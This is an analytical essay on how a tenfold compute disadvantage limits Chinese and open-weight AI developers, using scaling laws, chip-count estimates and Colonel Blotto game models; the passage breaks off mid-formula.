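# How a Compute Disadvantage Limits Catch-Up in AI, and Where Smaller Developers Can Still Lead

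## What compute does and what it means to lead or trail

Compute is the processing capacity used to develop and run AI models. Developers measure it in arithmetic operations, or by how many of a reference chip would do the same work. Many Chinese companies, and many makers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), own or rent about a tenth as much compute as the largest US developers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, starts from this gap. More compute has produced better models for a decade, so a company with a tenth as much might expect to trail the largest developers at everything.

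In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company from this group, released a model named Kimi K3. In blind comparisons, software developers preferred it to every leading US model for front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week later British and American government testers published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5.

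A developer with far less compute than its rivals can evidently still lead in some capability. How many capabilities it can lead in, and whether it could ever lead in most of them at once, depend on what additional compute improves and how quickly the returns diminish.

### Three uses of compute

Training compute is used for the final run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that run, the company does experiments, which include small trials, tests of whether a method still works at larger scale, the production of artificial training data, and sometimes whole models that it never releases. Inference compute runs the finished model each time somebody uses it.

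With more training compute, a company can train a larger model on more data. With more experiment compute, it can test more ideas, and test them on models closer in size to the final one. This matters because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Inference compute limits how many users a company can serve and how long the model can work on each answer. Users also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips.

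The final training run takes a small part of a developer's R&D compute budget. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those figures with their own estimates of what the companies' final runs cost, based on the number of operations in each run, the speed of the chips and a plausible range of rental prices. Final runs made up 12.3% of the total at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, counting only the runs behind released versions and not the trial runs that prepared for them.

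These numbers are rough. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video model, Hailuo, which might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Measuring in dollars also overstates how much computation the experiments involve, because research chips are idle more often.

If most of the money goes on finding out what works, though, a follower that learns the answer could skip much of the search. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier would then be expected to put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Both of these smaller companies still spend several times more on experiments than on the models they release, so a shortage of experiment compute probably hurts them in a way that does not show up in comparisons of finished models.

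Inference also earns revenue that can pay for more compute. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares in October 2026. Most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. (Epoch AI's reconstruction from press reports puts the 2025 split nearer 60 to 40.) In the second quarter, the company took in $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic thus uses a minority of its chips to earn the money that pays for the rest. A company with few chips faces a harder choice between using them to serve customers and using them for research that earns nothing yet.

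The boundaries between the three uses are blurring. Some training methods have the model produce huge numbers of trial answers, which is inference inside a training run. Researchers also now hand much of their programming to AI agents. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If those agents speed up research much, a company with more inference compute also gets more research done, and the capability gap could grow even if the ratio of compute stays the same. Epoch AI describes this as an uncertainty for the next few years.

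### Diminishing returns

The link between compute and performance follows what researchers call a scaling law. A language model in training learns to predict text, and its average error falls smoothly as training compute rises, roughly along the curve

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, L∞ is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of many runs. The exponent α is small. Suppose for illustration that it is 0.05. Ten times the compute then removes about 11% of the removable error, and the next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains. Halving the removable error would take about a million times the compute. Scores on broad collections of tests tend to behave in a similar way: each equal step up needs a multiple of the compute that the previous step needed, so going from 10 units to 100 buys about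 as much improvement as going from 1 to 10.

The gap between two competitors' models therefore depends on the ratio of their compute budgets and hardly at all on the absolute difference. If both multiply their compute by ten, the richer one's surplus in chips also grows tenfold, but the gap between their models stays about the same.

It also means that a tenfold budget does not buy anything like a tenfold better model. The poorer developer is one tenfold step behind. Few users would notice the difference when drafting an email, but small differences compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a chain of 32 steps in 52% of attempts if it cannot go back, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish only 19%. This may partly explain why K3 pleased people judging web pages but fell far behind in a long network attack, though nobody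 has shown that it does.

A scaling law of this kind describes average error over a large amount of text. It predicts a model's general level fairly well but particular skills poorly, so two models with the same average error can have quite different strengths.

### Effective compute

Developers also differ in how much they get out of each operation. Better algorithms, cleaner data and fuller use of the hardware all raise compute efficiency, and multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

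E = C × e

If a leader has 10 units of compute and an efficiency of 1, and a challenger has 1 unit and an efficiency of 3, their effective compute is 10 and 3. The leader's advantage shrinks from tenfold to about 3.3-fold. Because equal multiples of compute bring equal gains, the challenger has closed a little under half of the gap. To close all of it, the challenger would have to be ten times as efficient as the leader.

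An efficiency counts as an advantage only if the other side lacks it. If the leader adopts the challenger's methods, the efficiencies cancel and the gap returns to ten. Epoch AI applies this test to every proposed way of catching up. The test is hard to pass because large companies also read the research literature and can copy whatever smaller ones publish. Some inventions even favour the larger company. The essay's example is the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs. In that case e rises with C, and the simple product understates the leader's advantage.

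Analysts can't observe e directly, so they infer it from results, and it is easy to get wrong. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and speculates that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. These figures don't establish that DeepSeek was ten times as efficient, because R1 nearly matched o1 only on some benchmarks, and it came after o1, when DeepSeek already knew that a model of this type was possible.

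The choice of C can also mislead. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's whole development, including experiments, likely took more. Its reason is that OpenAI's research spending on compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Someone who compared only the final runs would credit ingenuity alone for gains that came partly from spending on experiments.

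### Pre-training and post-training

A single value of e for each developer is a simplification, because efficiency varies from one capability to another. It varies because of how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code, and picks up the general knowledge and command of language that every later use draws on. Post-training then shapes it for particular kinds of work. Developers show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Reinforcement learning requires tasks that can be scored, such as programming problems with automatic tests.

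Pre-training is mostly shared across capabilities. A developer does it once, and coding, translation and legal research all benefit. Much of post-training is more specific. Training on graded web-design tasks, for example, will help a lot with front-end coding but presumably little with breaking into networks. A small developer can therefore concentrate its post-training on one capability. It has no comparable way to save compute on pre-training, because a weak general model limits everything built on it.

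The division is approximate. Training a model to program may improve its reasoning in other fields, and a developer can weight the pre-training data towards the subject it cares about. Some capabilities also need a large training run of their own. Denain and Wu's median estimate is that MiniMax used about 40% of its final-run compute in 2025 on Hailuo, a product line that brought in about a third of the company's revenue.

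The amount of compute that post-training requires is also changing. As long as post-training needs far less compute than pre-training, a poorer company can afford as much of it as a rich one, at least in one field. That gets harder as the leaders learn to use more compute for post-training. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively.

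A specialist firm that downloads an open-weight model builds on pre-training someone else has paid for, so it has to fund only the specialized work. Its competitors can download the same model, so the saving helps the firm compete but doesn't give it an advantage over them.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Three days of headlines about K3 would have left a reader unsure what Moonshot had achieved. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* cites four pieces of evidence that each bear on a different claim: the front-end result, a general ranking above an Anthropic model, a price 40% lower than that model's, and older estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

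To lead overall, a developer needs the best model on some broad measure of capability. Someone has to decide what such a measure includes and how heavily to weight each part, so two reasonable measures can rank different models first. Moonshot said its K3 model still trailed the strongest proprietary systems overall, according to TechRepublic's *Kimi K3 Beats Claude in Frontend Coding Test*.

A developer has a targeted lead when it ranks first in one capability but trails overall. K3's result in front-end coding is an example. Such a lead matters more when the capability is broad, because nearly every developer can rank first in some category if the categories are narrow enough. A lead in something that many people pay for, or that makes other abilities possible, therefore deserves more weight than first place on a single test.

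A price lead means that no rival offers equal capability for less money, so it depends on which rivals are compared. K3 undercut Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but an analyst in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was both better and cheaper than K3. A low price is also weak evidence of low costs. Anthropic spent under $3 billion on compute for its customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter alone, so its prices cover much more than the cost of running the model. A competitor with a smaller research bill or more patient investors could charge much less without being any more efficient. Some developers may prefer to compete on price, as Epoch AI suggests of the Chinese ones, and trailing in capability is not a failure for them.

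The capability lag is the time a trailing developer takes to reach a level that the leader has already reached. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models had run about four months behind the best closed ones since January of that year, a gap about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until the company released Fable 5 in June. K3 had therefore overtaken a recent leader, which suggests a short lag on that ranking but does not show that K3 led. The comparison also covers only released models, so the true lag is longer if the leader is holding back a stronger one.

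A developer that stays four months behind is improving as fast as the leader, not catching up. The lag in months can also shrink even if the compute gap doesn't. If capability depended on effective compute alone, the lag in years would be log(gap) ÷ log(growth), where growth is the factor by which the leader's effective compute rises each year. The gap of 3.3 from the earlier example would then be a lag of about 13 months with threefold annual growth, and a little over six months with tenfold growth.

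## How large the compute gaps are

No AI developer publishes a full count of the chips it uses, so every figure for the compute gap is an estimate. In December 2026, Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan, who research AI chips and export policy, compared the five largest AI developers in the United States with the five largest in China. They estimate that at the end of 2026 the American developers have an average of 1.37 million B300 equivalents each, and the Chinese developers 130,000. The ratio is about 10, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18.

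Analysts usually compare AI chips with a reference chip by their rated speeds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes dividing the most operations per second a chip can perform on 8-bit numbers by the figure for Nvidia's H100, an older reference chip. Epoch AI does the same, so its numbers are in H100 equivalents. The B300, one of Nvidia's recent AI chips, is worth roughly two and a half H100s on this scale.

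Compute is very unevenly distributed within each group. OpenAI and Anthropic have about 1.8 million B300 equivalents each. Seed, the AI research division of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, has about 350,000, and DeepSeek has about 35,000. OpenAI has five times as much compute as Seed and fifty times as much as DeepSeek. Seed's tenfold advantage over DeepSeek is as large as the gap between the two national averages. Seed has more than half of the Chinese group's total, and the other four Chinese developers average about 75,000, one-eighteenth of the American average.

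### Gaps between Western developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five US developers a year earlier, at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
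| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The average is about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 490,000 B300 equivalents. If Pilz and Khan's group is the same five, its average must have grown almost threefold during 2026. That is plausible, since OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget.

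OpenAI had nearly three times as much compute as SpaceXAI and about one and a half times as much as Anthropic. A year later, Pilz and Khan estimated that Anthropic had as much compute as OpenAI. Both companies rent most of their hardware from cloud providers, so a developer with fast-growing revenue can close a gap of this size within a year. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

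The estimates for Google and Meta are the least certain, because their AI laboratories share chips with the rest of the company. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the count for each laboratory excludes chips that its parent company rents to outsiders, such as those Google rents to Anthropic. Analysts have to infer the internal split, so DeepMind's interval is wide, from 1 million to 2.5 million.

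Below these five the gaps are much wider, and good figures are scarce. Epoch AI places Mistral, the leading French developer, among the relatively compute-poor. Universities are further behind still. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025, as such machines went from scientific tools to industrial equipment. Performance doubled every nine months, and hardware cost doubled every year. At that rate, a leading machine bought by a university would have a sixteenth of the performance of a new one after three years. By March 2025 the largest system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware. In 2021 an academic group trained RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, on 64 chips.

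### Chips in a country and chips its companies use

The measured compute gap between countries depends on what analysts count. Pilz and Khan find a ratio of about 11 to 1 between the chips located in the United States and those located in China. The ratio is about 8 to 1 for the compute that each country's companies use, including what they rent, and about 6 to 1 for memory bandwidth.

The second ratio is lower because Chinese companies rent many chips abroad. If the American total were the same in both comparisons, the drop from 11 to 8 would mean that rentals add nearly 40% to the compute inside China. ByteDance does much of this renting. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has described it as the biggest customer of the US cloud company Oracle, and expected one of their joint clusters in Southeast Asia to reach perhaps 250,000 B300 equivalents in summer 2026. If Seed can use that cluster,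 it would provide most of Seed's estimated compute. MiniMax depends even more on renting. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, it told investors that it owns no training clusters and called this a "light-asset" strategy.

A count by location would miss all of this, but a count by user is much harder because cloud providers don't publish lists of their customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound comes from rentals that journalists have confirmed. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and the end of 2025, of which about 9 million were available for anyone to rent. Those 9 million would be more than five times the compute that Pilz and Khan assign to the five largest Chinese developers combined, so the upper bound rules out very little.

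Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, so the processor often waits for data. Bandwidth can therefore matter more than operations per second for serving users, although the reverse is true for training.

China's chips do relatively well on this measure, partly because of the export rules. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers to stay under the US limits. It has about 15% of the H100's rated speed on 8-bit numbers but slightly more memory bandwidth. An H20 therefore counts for very little in H100 equivalents, although it can be good for running a finished model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found a similar pattern when it compared Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family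 that includes the B300, with the older H200. It estimated that Blackwell had a 1.5-fold advantage in training. In inference, it found the two near parity for many kinds of work, but Blackwell was up to five times better at the kind that suited it most. So even if the headline ratio is right, a Chinese developer may be less than ten times worse off at serving users and more than ten times worse off at training.

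### Where China's chips come from

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024. According to Epoch AI, about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally that year, mostly H20s and H800s, which Nvidia had slowed down for export. Official sales then paused when the US government tightened its rules on the H20. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, which Epoch AI cautions may differ from speed in use.

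Huawei still makes far less than Nvidia sells to the rest of the world. Its chips are slower, and it produces fewer of them. Multiplying the two shortfalls, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of compute at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The tightest constraint at present is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this type as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same two years, however, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold, so slow chips would take over from scarce memory as the main problem. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own memory supply in 2028, it would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. (The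 memory and speed ratios for 2026 multiply to a gap far above 25, so the two calculations presumably count different supplies of memory.)

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Cottier (2026) calculates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that this is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Horinger's capacity equals a little over 30,000 B300s, about as much as Pilz and Khan estimate for all of DeepSeek.

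Horinger cost about $6.4 billion. xAI paid only slightly more for the hardware in the first Colossus, which had well over twice the computing capacity, although the two sums may not cover the same items. Epoch AI expects Horinger's power to double by early 2028 and its compute to rise by about three quarters, to 141,000 H100 equivalents. A company can use several data centers and rent others, so the gap between two sites does not measure the gap between countries or developers. The gap between sites does matter for the largest training runs, which are easier to do on chips in one place.

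Money is also short. Alibaba, one of China's biggest investors in AI, planned to spend over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, Kyle Chan noted in April 2026 testimony published by Brookings. Chan attributed the compute shortage at Chinese AI companies, especially startups, to limited capital as well as export controls. If more chips were for sale, ByteDance would benefit immediately, but startups would still need the money to buy them.

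### Smuggled chips and interested estimators

Undeclared chips may be the largest unknown in the Chinese figures. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports data showing more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the smuggled chips delivered as much compute per watt as OpenAI's, they would equal around 1.4 million H100s, or 550,000 B300s. Pilz and Khan estimate that the five largest Chinese developers have the equivalent of only about 650,000 B300s between them. Nobody knows how many of the smuggled chips those five use, but an error in counting them could change the ratio substantially.

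AI models provide some of the best evidence of which developers have restricted chips. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026) examined the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. Training starts from random values, and the numerical patterns in those values differ slightly depending on the chip that generated them. Traces of the patterns survive in the finished model. Six models released since April 2026 match Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies match Nvidia's previous generation. Unemployment Labs reproduced the pattern on Blackwell hardware for Kimi K3 and one DeepSeek model.

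This is fairly strong evidence that the companies had access to Blackwell chips when they set up the models. It is natural to infer that they also trained the models on those chips, but the evidence doesn't show this directly. The method can't determine how many chips a company had, or whether it bought or smuggled them or rented them in another country, so it does little to narrow the estimate of the gap.

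Pilz and Khan also have an interest in the policy that their numbers inform. Khan co-wrote an October 2025 report for IFP on whether the United States should sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip for the Chinese market. It estimated that in 2026 the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China if there were no chip exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much if the government allowed B30A exports. Both ratios count only newly acquired chips, so they can change much more in a year than a ratio of total installed compute. It is hard to say which way an interest in the policy would push an estimate, because supporters of export controls can cite a large gap as proof that the controls work and a small one as a reason to tighten them.

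Other estimates are similar. The writer Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times as much compute capacity as China. Epoch AI's data are the most detailed check, but they aren't fully independent of Pilz's estimates. Pilz has worked with Epoch AI's researchers on supercomputer data, and Epoch AI thanks him for comments on its count of who owns the world's chips. If the shared data on chip sales are wrong, both sets of estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

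### From total compute to a single training run

A developer with ten times as much total compute as a competitor may not use ten times as much to train a competing model. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to inference. In 2025 the split was roughly even. Within research and development, experiments use most of the compute, and the share used for final training runs ranges from about a tenth at OpenAI to over a fifth at MiniMax.

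Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10. The leader divides its compute as OpenAI does. The follower uses 3 units to serve users and divides the other 7 between experiments and final training runs in the same proportions as MiniMax.

| Use | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 50 | 3 | 17 |
| Experiments | 45.2 | 5.4 | 8 |
| Final training runs | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3 |
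| Total | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The follower's final training runs use a third as much compute as the leader's. If the follower divided its compute as Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) does, the gap would be nearly sixfold. Putting more into final runs leaves the follower with less compute for other uses, above all serving users. The share for serving users is hypothetical, and the leader's shares come from two different years, so the exact ratios mean little. But any follower that puts a larger share of its compute into final runs than the leader does will have a smaller gap there than in total compute.

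Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and its total compute spending that year was more than ten times that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If those two companies spent equal amounts, Anthropic spent more than twenty times as much as either one. Both still trained models that compete with recent American ones, and the final training runs took up only a small part of their small budgets.

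The figures for final runs cover all the models a developer releases in a year, so a follower can also put more compute into each model by releasing fewer. MiniMax did the opposite when it spent heavily on its video model. Another option is to train for longer. A run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed in use and the time they work, so half as many chips can do the same run in twice the time, if the company can wait.

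Even DeepSeek's estimated fleet is large by the standards of a few years ago. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100s could handle dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. DeepSeek's 35,000 B300 equivalents come to nearly 90,000 H100s, enough for at least two such runs. The gap in a single run can also be much smaller than the gap in total compute, and RoseTTAFold is an extreme case. Training it took about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, against about 3 × 10^21 for AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program it was meant to match. That is about a twofold gap, although DeepMind could draw on Google's data centers and the academics behind RoseTTAFold had 64 chips.

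The size of a developer's training runs is poor evidence of its total compute. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between the top US and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically, but says it lacks enough data to track total budgets in the same way. It weakly guesses that the overall gap has stayed about the same. The largest runs also don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. A leader that uses most of its chips for experiments and inference can also move some of them to a larger final run when it sees a reason to, while a follower that has already put all the compute it can spare into one run can't.

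## Models of when a smaller budget can lead in one area

A developer with many chips also has many uses for them, so a smaller rival may be able to outspend it on one capability. Suppose that a leader has R times as much compute as a follower, that both get the same improvement from each unit, and that ability in an area depends only on what a developer spends there. Let s_L and s_F be the shares of their budgets that the leader and the follower put into the area. The follower then leads if

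s_F > R × s_L

If the leader has 10 times the follower's compute, a follower that puts 40% of its budget into one area leads there only if the leader puts in less than 4% of its own. This threshold rises in proportion to the follower's efficiency, so a follower three times as efficient in that area would keep its lead until the leader's share reached 12%.

The same condition limits how many areas the follower can lead in. Adding it up across those areas shows that the leader's total spending on them must be less than 1/R of its budget, in this case a tenth. If the leader spread its compute evenly over 100 areas, the follower could lead in at most nine. It could lead in more if the leader spent little on some areas, but those would mostly be areas the leader considered unimportant.

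### Adding a shared base

Ability in an area also depends on the general model underneath, and this makes things much harder for the follower. As an illustration, suppose that

ability = √(G × S)

where G is the compute spent on the general base and S is the compute spent on the area. The leader has 10 units and puts 5 into its base. The follower has 1 unit and puts 0.5 into its base and 0.5 into the area, which is its best split under this formula. Its ability is then √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The leader falls short of that only if it spends less than 0.05 units on the area, or 0.5% of its budget. Without the shared base, the follower's 0.5 units would beat any spending below 0.5 units, or 5%. The threshold is ten times lower because the leader's advantage now counts twice, once in the base and once in the area.

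The square root arbitrarily gives the base and the specialized training equal weight. If the base had a fifth of the weight (ability = G^0.2 × S^0.8), the leader would lose the area by spending less than 2.8% of its budget there. If the base had four fifths, the threshold would be 0.0005%, so the leader could win with almost no spending there. Nobody has measured these weights for real models, but a follower's chances should be best where specialized training matters more than general ability.

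A follower that starts from an open-weight base model can put its whole compute budget into the one area. How much this helps depends on how good the base model is, measured here by the compute needed to build it.

| Follower's base | Follower's spending on the area | Leader loses the area if it spends less than |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, 0.5 units | 0.5 units | 0.05 units (0.5% of its budget) |
| Open, worth 1 unit | 1 unit | 0.2 units (2%) |
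| Open, worth 2.5 units | 1 unit | 0.5 units (5%) |
| Open, worth 5 units | 1 unit | 1 unit (10%) |

An open base as good as the leader's removes the penalty completely. Even one worth a fifth as much raises the threshold fourfold.

Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, took this route in March 2026 when it built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A Cursor executive said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, against 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Its successor, built on the same base, ranked first on one hard programming test and third on a broader index of coding agents, according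 to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor may have paid something for the base, since Moonshot described Cursor's access as part of an "authorized commercial partnership" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

The formula also gives the point at which a company should build its own base instead of downloading one. Suppose the company has a budget b and can download a base worth B. If it uses that base as it is, G × S equals B × b. If it builds its own, G × S is at most b²/4. Building is better once b is more than four times B.

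Cursor's own training on Composer 2 used about three times the compute of the base, so borrowing was the better choice. By June it had access to far more compute because SpaceX was buying the company. The deal would give Cursor 10 to 20 times its previous compute, according to Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026). Cursor dropped the Kimi base and, together with SpaceXAI, pre-trained a new model from scratch on more than 100,000 chips. Both decisions fit the formula, but I wouldn't call that a test of it, because the factor of four comes from an invented function and Cursor wanted the new model to do more than write code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, thinks scale is the only lasting advantage at this stage, according to 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026), though that view suits a company that has just gained so many chips.

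### Colonel Blotto

So far the leader's spending has been fixed. A leader that knew which area the follower had chosen could outspend it there, so both sides have reason to keep their plans secret and to guess the other's. Game theorists study this problem with the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel first described in 1921. Two players simultaneously divide fixed budgets among n fields. Whoever puts more into a field wins it, and each player tries to win as many fields as possible. Any fixed plan loses to an opponent who can predict it, so good players randomize how they divide their budgets.

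The game is easy to state and hard to solve. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, recount that a solution for two fields appeared in 1950, and that the economist Brian Roberson extended it to three or more fields of equal value, with unequal budgets, only in 2006. If the weaker player has budget A and the stronger one B, the weaker player's expected share of the fields is

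- A/(2B), if A/B is at least 2/n
- 2/n − 2B/(n²A), if A/B is between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n
- zero, if A/B is 1/n or less.

A separate solution covers the narrow range between 1/n and 1/(n − 1). The second formula comes from *Errata* (Roberson, 2010), which corrects the original paper. If the weaker side has a tenth of its rival's budget and there are 20 fields, A/B is exactly 2/n and the first two formulas both give 0.05, so the weaker side wins one field in 20 on average.

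The leader has 10 units and puts a random amount between 0 and 1 into each field, half a unit on average. The follower can do no better than to pick two fields at random and split its single unit between them at a random point. It has an even chance of winning each, so it wins one on average.

Randomizing helps the leader when there are many fields. A follower could win nine of 100 fields from a leader known to spread its budget evenly, but wins only five on average from one that randomizes. The formulas give these averages for other cases:

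| Number of fields | Fields won with a 5-fold gap | With a 10-fold gap | With a 50-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

DeepSeek, with about a fiftieth of OpenAI's compute, would not lead in any field unless AI had more than 50 separate fields. Nobody knows how many there are, counting the capabilities a developer can improve separately rather than the categories on a leaderboard.

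The zeros in the table depend on the assumption that unspent resources are worthless. A leader with ten times the budget can then put enough into each of ten fields to make the follower's position hopeless. But compute always has other uses, such as serving customers. In *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, Roberson and Kvasov (2010) let players keep what they don't spend, and find that the follower's position never becomes hopeless. If each of the ten fields is worth 10 units, then by their formulas the leader spends 9.5 of its 10 units on average and the follower spends half of its one unit, which leaves the follower a small chance.

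Luck helps the smaller developer more. The developer that spends more on a research problem does not always solve it first. Paarporn and Marden describe a version of the model in which a player's chance of winning a field equals its share of the total spending there. If both sides spread their budgets evenly, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget has a one in 11 chance of winning each field, so it wins about 1.8 of 20 fields on average.

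These models don't predict which fields the follower will win, because they treat all fields as alike. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) allows the players to value fields differently. In its solution, the player with the smaller budget competes as the stronger side in a field if the field's value to that player, relative to its value to the rival, is above a cutoff. A company that sells only a coding tool might compete this way in coding against a company with a dozen products. But the model can have several equilibria with different cutoffs, so it does not always predict a single set of winners.

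### Similar methods and comparative advantage

Colonel Blotto assumes that a unit of spending does as much for one player as for the other. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, drop that assumption. In their model each of N developers chooses how much to invest in each of several capabilities. A production function, F_i, turns developer i's investments, x_i, into levels of ability. The developer tries to maximize

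u_i = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ_{j≠i} Σ_k w_k σ(F_i(x_i)_k − F_j(x_j)_k) − c(Σ_k x_{i,k})

For each rival j and capability k, the formula takes the difference between the two developers' abilities. The function σ converts this difference into the probability that developer i's model wins a head-to-head comparison, which is one half when the two are equal. Narrowing a gap raises this probability, so a developer gains even if it stays behind, whereas second place in a Blotto field is worth nothing. The weights w_k reflect how much each capability counts, and the last term, c, is the cost of the developer's total investment.

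Raman and colleagues prove that developers with similar production functions can end up with similar capability profiles. If the functions are identical, there is an equilibrium (a set of choices that no developer would gain by changing alone) in which both make the same investments. If the functions and their slopes differ by at most a small amount ε, the profiles also differ only slightly. Their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two profiles have the same proportions, falls short of 1 by at most a multiple of ε². The proof requires that returns diminish quickly enough and that the equilibrium is stable enough that small differences in methods don't lead to large differences in investment.

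This is discouraging for a poorer developer that uses the leader's methods. If two capabilities are weighted equally and both developers get the same logarithmic returns in each, then each developer divides its investment evenly, and the one with higher costs trails in both. It has no reason to concentrate on one capability, because the first unit invested in either brings the largest gain. But the theorem about similar profiles does not strictly cover a tenfold compute gap. The model represents differences in cost as differences in production functions, so a large enough gap makes the functions dissimilar even if the methods are the same.

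Developers again have an incentive to concentrate their investment when σ is so steep that small differences in ability decide nearly every comparison. Raman and colleagues show that with a steep enough σ, their model may have no equilibrium in which each developer keeps to a fixed plan. In their example with one capability, a developer that has invested nothing would gain by jumping ahead of the leader, and the leader would then want to respond. A developer that wants to be first, rather than just win more comparisons, is closer to this case.

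Specialization can also last if the developers are good at different things. In the paper's Example 1 there are two developers and two equally weighted capabilities. In each capability,

ability = productivity × log(1 + investment)

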